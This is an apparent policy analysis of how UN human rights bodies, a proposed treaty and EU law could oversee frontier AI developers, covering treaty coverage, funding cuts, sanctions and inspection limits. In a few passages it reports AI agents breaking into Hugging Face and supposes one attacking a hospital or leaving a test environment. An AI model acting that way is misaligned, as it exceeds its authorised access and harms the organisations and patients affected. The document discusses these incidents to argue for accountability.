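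States have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights since 2014. It would require states that join to make companies respect human rights throughout their supply chains. A week of talks in Geneva in October 2026 produced only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February, according to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*.

The negotiators still disagree about which companies the treaty should cover. China, South Africa, the Gulf states and others want it to apply only to transnational companies, while the European Union, Britain and Brazil want it to apply to all companies. The German newspaper says China takes this position to protect its state-owned firms. The narrower version would probably not cover a Chinese developer that sold a crowd-monitoring model only to Chinese police forces, however powerful the model was.

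They also disagree about where victims may sue. Suppose an AI agent built by a Californian company deletes a Ghanaian clinic's records, and patients die as a result. If the families can sue only in Ghana, they may win a judgment against a company that has no money there and keeps its logs in California. Being able to sue in California too would give them a chance of getting the logs and collecting the money.

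Even a strong treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States voted against opening the negotiations in 2014 and is very unlikely to join. John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, thought the subject was too broad for one detailed treaty because it includes everything from mine safety to data protection. He thought negotiators would have to fall back on abstract language. Developers could not work out from such language what to test before releasing a model.

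The European Union has moved faster, with a 2024 due diligence directive that requires large companies to look for and address human rights risks in their operations and supply chains. But in December 2025, after lobbying by European and American companies, lawmakers and member states reduced the number of companies it covers and delayed compliance until July 2029, according to Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026).

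The directive now applies to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Microsoft and Google easily qualify, but a small laboratory with a dangerous model might not, because the thresholds are based on a company's size rather than the harm it could do. The directive covers suppliers and, on the selling side, mainly firms that store, transport or distribute goods for the company. It largely excludes what customers do with a product, such as when a police force buys a model and uses it to track protesters.

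Governments could restore the original scope and extend it to customers. Companies would object that they cannot supervise every buyer, and that more duties would mostly produce more paperwork. The concern about paperwork is reasonable, but supervision is easier when AI is sold as an online service. The developer runs the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer who misuses it, as Microsoft did.

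### The host states are hard to reach

The United States and China have joined different treaties, so UN committees can ask them about different things.

| Treaty | AI questions it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Surveillance, threats to life | Joined | Signed but never ratified |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Jobs, welfare, health | Signed but never ratified | Joined |
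| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Children's data, chatbots for children | Signed but never ratified | Joined |
| Convention on discrimination against women | Biased hiring, fake sexual images | Signed but never ratified | Joined |
| Convention on racial discrimination | Biased policing and face recognition | Joined | Joined |
| Individual complaints under any of these | Depends on the treaty | Not accepted | Not accepted |

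The Human Rights Committee, which has done the most on surveillance and threats to life, therefore cannot review mainland China, though it can review Hong Kong and Macau, where the Covenant still applies. It can review the United States, but it cannot hear a complaint from an American who says the government failed to protect her from a developer. A person in France, where the developer Mistral is based, could bring such a complaint once the French courts had rejected it.

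Both countries could strengthen the hold by joining the treaties they have not yet joined and accepting complaints. In the United States, joining requires approval by two-thirds of the Senate, and several of these treaties have gone unratified for decades. Joining might also change less than expected. When the United States ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it declared that people could not enforce the treaty's main provisions in American courts without further legislation.

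The Universal Periodic Review should cover both countries whatever treaties they have joined. The United States left the Human Rights Council in 2025 but is still obliged to undergo the review. It stayed away in November 2025 and again on 10 November 2026, and no other country has missed its review twice, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026). A State Department spokesperson accused the Council of a "persistent failure to condemn the most egregious human rights violators", according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026). The Council does include governments with bad records, but the review examines them too, and even North Korea takes part.

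The Council has postponed its review of the United States to 18–29 January 2027, according to Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed*. It followed a precedent from 2013, when Israel missed its review and returned nine months later. Postponement works for a government that wants to protest and then return, but the United States has given no sign of returning.

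Rights groups want the Council to hold the review without the United States. UN insiders worry that other governments would then stay away too, leaving campaigners to present evidence without the government concerned in the room. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have also suggested that Türk update the Council on rights in the United States early in 2027. This seems the better option because it doesn't require Washington's agreement and would leave the rules of the review intact. He could cover what the US government has done about AI developers, although it would not have to respond.

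The boycott probably hurts the UN more in general than it does on AI. The review covers every human right in a single session, and states had prepared questions for the United States on topics including the death penalty and restrictions on abortion, so AI developers would have been discussed for a few minutes at most.

China appears more cooperative because it attends its reviews and usually answers letters. But it has left many requests for expert visits unconfirmed, so UN experts have little chance to talk to its developers or the people their products affect.

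### The sanctions on Albanese

The US government has also punished a UN expert who wrote to American companies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese in July 2025. The sanctions bar her from entering the United States, using its banks and payment systems, or doing business with anyone based there, according to Daily Sabah's *US reimposes sanctions on UN expert Francesca Albanese*.

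Rubio acted under an executive order against foreigners who help the International Criminal Court (ICC) pursue Americans or certain allies. But he also complained about her "threatening letters to dozens of entities worldwide, including major American companies", in which she recommended prosecutions, according to JNS's *US appeals court reinstates sanctions against Francesca Albanese*. (JNS is a pro-Israel news agency.)

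Francesca Albanese's husband and daughter challenged the US sanctions against her, and in May 2026 a federal judge suspended them on free speech grounds. Nine days later an appeals court put that ruling on hold, and the Treasury put her back on its sanctions list. *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to maintain suspension of US sanctions* (Ben-David, 2026) reports that an attempt to keep the sanctions suspended failed in June. In September the government told the appeals court that the US Constitution does not protect what a foreigner says abroad, according to JNS's *First Amendment doesn’t protect Albanese’s overseas speech, Trump admin says*.

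The sanctions were still in force in late November. By then another judge, Jesse Furman, had barred the government from penalising people for providing "speech-based services" to anyone sanctioned under the order, according to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*. He upheld the president's power to issue the order against ICC judges the same day, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*.

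Furman's ruling could protect Albanese's sources. Under the order, an engineer in Seattle who explained a cloud contract to her might have been providing a prohibited service. If the ruling survives, the government could not use the order to punish him for talking to her, though he could still lose his job.

The order concerns the ICC, so it would not clearly apply to a rapporteur who only asked a developer about its safeguards. She might still hesitate, because her work is unpaid and sanctions could cut her off from American banks and payment cards. The UN could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on whether the sanctions violate her immunity as a UN expert. In 1999 the court advised that Malaysia had to respect the immunity of Param Cumaraswamy, a special rapporteur whom companies had sued over a magazine interview. But he faced lawsuits rather than sanctions, and the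 US government could disregard an advisory opinion.

### Rules in the countries where developers sell

Other governments can set conditions for developers that want to sell to their citizens. Companies that use an AI practice banned by the EU's AI Act face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. But those bans cover how companies and governments use AI on people. They do not limit models' capabilities, which worry Türk most.

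The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if they are based in California or Beijing. These rules are close to some of what Türk asked host states to require. UN experts could also press the AI Office to use its powers and to publish more of what it learns.

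However, European law cannot fully replace action by the host states. A developer can launch late in Europe or not at all. The incidents of July 2026 also happened during tests, and it is unclear how well rules for the European market would control a model that a company is still testing internally. If such a model broke into a hospital in Canada, European officials might not hear about it until late.

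### The UN is short of money

The treaty bodies lost about 40 per cent of their scheduled meeting time in 2026, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026). This postponed 51 reviews of states and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints. The Human Rights Committee lost a whole session for the second year running, and the gap between reviews of the same state could reach 14 years. ISHR also reports that cuts affect about one in four thematic mandates, or roughly a dozen special rapporteurs and working groups. In February the deputy human rights chief said that even the unpaid experts could not do some of their work, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Financial Crisis Threatens to Halt Human Rights Work* (2026).

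The UN is short of money mainly because the United States has withheld billions of dollars in dues and China has paid late, as Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) explains. By July 2026 the United States had paid about $160 million of the $2 billion it owed for the year's regular budget. China still owed about $428 million, according to The National's *UN member states approve budget reform to ease ‘Kafkaesque’ cash crisis* (2026).

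The shortage also affects peacekeeping, so neither government seems to be withholding money to protect its AI companies. But China has joined Russia in leading efforts to cut the UN's human rights budget in particular, according to ISHR's *How States try to defund human rights at the UN*, which uses data from 2019 to 2024.

In June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to change a budget rule that had made the UN's cash shortage worse. Suppose the UN plans to spend $100 in a year but receives only $80 and spends all of it. Under the old rule, the missing $20 counted as unspent, and the UN had to credit $20 to its members, including those that had not paid. Under the new rule, adopted for a four-year trial, the UN returns only unspent money that it has received. As a result, it will not have to credit members $420 million in January 2027, more than a tenth of its regular budget.

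The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the budget rule change would stop the boat from sinking but would not make it seaworthy, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He said the only real fix was for members to pay in full. He expected the United States to end 2026 about $1.8 billion in arrears if it paid nothing more.

Voluntary donations could pay for a small technical team at OHCHR more quickly. But a donor would probably want some say in the team's work, and the donors with the most interest in AI include the companies the team would examine. In 2017, Microsoft agreed to give OHCHR $5 million. A similar gift from a frontier developer today would raise doubts about any report that cleared the developer, even if the report was fair.

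More money would restore the cancelled sessions and let experts travel, but it would not make a reluctant government act. The Human Rights Committee was meeting normally when it criticised American surveillance in 2014 and 2023, and Congress expanded the programme anyway.

### The UN cannot inspect models and works slowly

The Next Web reports that 15 American state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state attorney general can go to court if a company destroys its records. A UN special rapporteur has no such power, but can send the company a letter and wait 60 days for a reply.

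UN officials can comment quickly enough, as Türk did in early September about the July incidents, but they are slow to establish facts that a company has not already disclosed. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and users complain in March that it reveals private information. If a rapporteur writes to the company in May, the reply is due in July, and she may not be able to present her findings to the Council until the following June. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model and can say that it has fixed the problem. She has no way to check whether the new model has the same fault for the same reason.

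Türk proposes independent verification. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, made a similar proposal in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (May 2026). It asked for binding requirements on companies to disclose risks before release, accept independent audits and carry out structured "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

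The best argument against creating a UN inspectorate now is that its inspectors would not know what to inspect for. IHRB points out that there are no widely accepted, independent methods for checking whether an AI system meets standards on safety, fairness or rights. A nuclear inspector can compare the uranium in a store with the amount a government declared. An AI inspector might find that a model refused to help with a cyberattack in 990 of 1,000 attempts, but there is no agreed rule for deciding whether ten failures are too many. The answer would also depend on how hard the testers had tried to get the model to help.

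Access would be another problem, because the US and Chinese governments treat frontier models as strategic assets and would not readily let foreign engineers examine them. Their reluctance would be partly justified, since anyone who copied a model during an inspection could strip out its safeguards. National institutes face fewer of these difficulties because their own governments have cleared the staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models.

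UN experts could rely on inspections done by others, as David Kaye relied on Citizen Lab for his report on spyware. The inspectors would need to publish enough detail or answer the experts' questions in confidence. Citizen Lab could examine victims' phones without NSO's permission, but much of the evidence about a frontier model is on the developer's servers. Anthropic has offered to admit outside evaluators, who would be more useful to the UN if their contracts let them report a serious danger without the company's approval.

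### Do the new AI forums help or compete?

The UN now has two bodies devoted to AI that are separate from its human rights system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027.

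The panel's first findings give the human rights bodies some of the expertise they lack. Secretary-General António Guterres summarised them as warnings about the speed of AI, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the loss of shared truth, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He also asked governments for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. If governments agreed on such methods, future inspectors would have a standard to measure these systems against.

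The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarises research and has no power over any government, but in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights relied on its findings when it ruled that Switzerland had done too little to protect people from climate change. The Human Rights Committee could use the AI panel's findings in the same way. If an American official told the Committee that nobody could have foreseen an AI system attacking a hospital, it could point to a UN scientific report that predicted it.

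The Dialogue might displace the human rights bodies. Guterres thanked the UN's telecommunications agency, its education and culture agency and its technology office for their work on the Dialogue's secretariat, but did not mention OHCHR. The Dialogue does not review individual countries or hear complaints. A government that does not want to discuss its surveillance could say that AI belongs in the Dialogue, much as several governments said in 2013 that autonomous weapons belonged in a disarmament forum. The Dialogue also covers only civilian AI, not the military uses that have caused some of the sharpest disputes.

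Companies may also prefer the easier requests. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test AI systems for risks to children, prevent sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human support. These are good rules, but the pledge does not mention profiling children for advertising, which the Committee on the Rights of the Child told states in 2021 to ban. A company could therefore get credit for signing the pledge while still profiling children.

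So far the forums have added more to the human rights bodies' work than they have taken from it. The Council adopted its own AI resolution three months after the Dialogue met, and no government appears to have cited the Dialogue as a reason to stop it. IHRB wants the Dialogue to define how it relates to existing UN processes. One way would be to let a treaty body send the panel written questions, such as how reliably a developer can stop an AI agent from leaving a test environment.

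Closer links could harm the panel, though. Governments will more easily tolerate a scientific report that does not accuse any of them, and they might fight harder over who sits on the panel if its answers could be used in a finding against them. The panel also works mainly from existing research, so when developers publish little, it lacks information just as Türk does. IHRB asked what leverage the UN would have if the major AI companies refused to take part, and Guterres did not answer that question in his speech to the Dialogue.

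### Is human rights law the wrong tool?

Some critics think human rights law would be a poor fit for frontier AI even if the UN had money, inspectors and cooperative governments. In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2021), the Belgian legal scholar Nathalie Smuha discusses the common criticisms that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. She doesn't think these are reasons to give up on human rights, but concludes that the rights will not achieve much until lawmakers turn them into specific rules and strengthen enforcement.

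A developer's position makes the complaint about abstraction understandable. Suppose tests show that a model gives a trained chemist slightly more help with nerve agents than a search engine does. The right to life clearly matters here, but it provides no threshold for how much extra help is too much. A company's safety framework at least contains one, even if the company chose it.

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies online speech, made a related criticism in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), which is about how platforms decide which posts to remove. She argued that human rights law leaves so much room for interpretation that a platform could adopt its language and gain legitimacy without changing much. NSO Group claimed to meet the Guiding Principles while its customers kept hacking journalists, which supports her argument. A frontier developer could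 just as easily publish a long human rights assessment and then release its model as planned.

Smuha made the complaint about individualism more forcefully in *Beyond the Individual* (2021), which argued that European law relied too heavily on individuals who could show that they had suffered harm. AI may also damage things that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. Smuha suggested borrowing from environmental law, which often lets people demand information or challenge a decision without showing that it injured them personally.

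Catastrophic risk makes the problem harder because complaints and court cases usually come after the harm, and they work best when the harm is small enough for people to survive and bring a claim.

### What general comment 36 requires

The Human Rights Committee's general comment 36, which also covers autonomous weapons, answers part of this criticism. It says that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies, and that a state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies. It also says that states must regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. On that reading, the US government already has a duty to take reasonable steps if it knows that a Californian developer's agents may endanger patients in another country. The government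 would dispute that its duty extends to people abroad, as it does in the case of surveillance.

Courts have applied the same idea to industrial hazards. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the right to life. The danger was foreseeable, even though nobody could have known which residents would die. The case also shows the weakness of relying on courts, because the judgment came 11 years after the explosion.

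A distant or disputed danger is harder to fit into the rule. Ioane Teitiota complained to the Committee after New Zealand deported him to Kiribati, a Pacific island state where he said rising seas threatened his life. The Committee took the danger seriously but found no violation, partly because the 10 to 15 years he described would give Kiribati and other countries time to protect people. A government could similarly argue that any AI catastrophe is years away and that safeguards will improve. It could add that scientists can measure sea-level rise but disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

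General comment 36 gives states a duty to prevent harm but sets no threshold for how likely the harm must be before they act. A 50 per cent chance that a model will disable a hospital's computers is surely enough to require action. It is less clear what the law requires for a 1 per cent chance that a model will help to kill a million people. Multiplying the figures gives 10,000 expected deaths, but human rights bodies do not usually decide cases that way, and experts' estimates of the probability might differ by a factor of a hundred.

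The Committee could write a general comment on AI that defines the duty more precisely. For example, it could say that a state must require tests for certain dangerous abilities, learn of serious incidents within days and have the legal power to halt a release. This would give critics and governments a clearer standard than "effective guardrails". But drafting the comment would take a long time, and the technical parts could be out of date when it was finished. The Committee would do better to specify who must have the information and the power to act, and leave the thresholds to technical bodies that can revise them.

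A strong duty to prevent catastrophe could also threaten other rights. A government might cite the right to life to justify scanning everyone's chatbot conversations for questions about viruses. Most safety frameworks offer little guidance on when that would go too far. Human rights law sets a limit by requiring the scanning to pass the same test as any other surveillance. This may be its most useful contribution to frontier AI, since engineers' estimates of how dangerous a model is cannot determine how much privacy a government may take away in response.

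### Which conditions for change are missing?

Five conditions help explain why Facebook and Microsoft changed course while most companies in the settlement database did not. Frontier developers meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specific findings | Mostly missing; Türk relied heavily on what developers and the press had already published |
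| Named product or customer | Mostly missing; his letter addressed the whole industry |
| Press attention | Present |
| Staff or investor pressure | Partly present; some staff have protested or resigned, but with little reference to the UN |
| Low cost of complying | Present for sharing information about incidents; missing for limits on self-improvement |

Of these conditions, UN experts could do most to supply specific findings and a named product. An expert could write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and ask which safeguards failed, whether the same thing had happened in earlier tests, which outsiders had read the logs, and what the company had done for the organisations affected. OpenAI could answer without accepting anyone's view on whether AI might destroy humanity. Reporters and staff could then compare the answers with what they knew.

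The company might still refuse to answer, especially if its lawyers were worried about lawsuits. But the question would at least be precise, and an American attorney general or the EU's AI Office could then use their legal powers to ask it.

Even after receiving a precise letter, a developer that limited self-improvement alone would lose ground to its rivals. It would lose less ground if every developer had to obey the same limit and could check that the others were obeying it. For most of the industry, that would take a rule that both the United States and China were willing to enforce.
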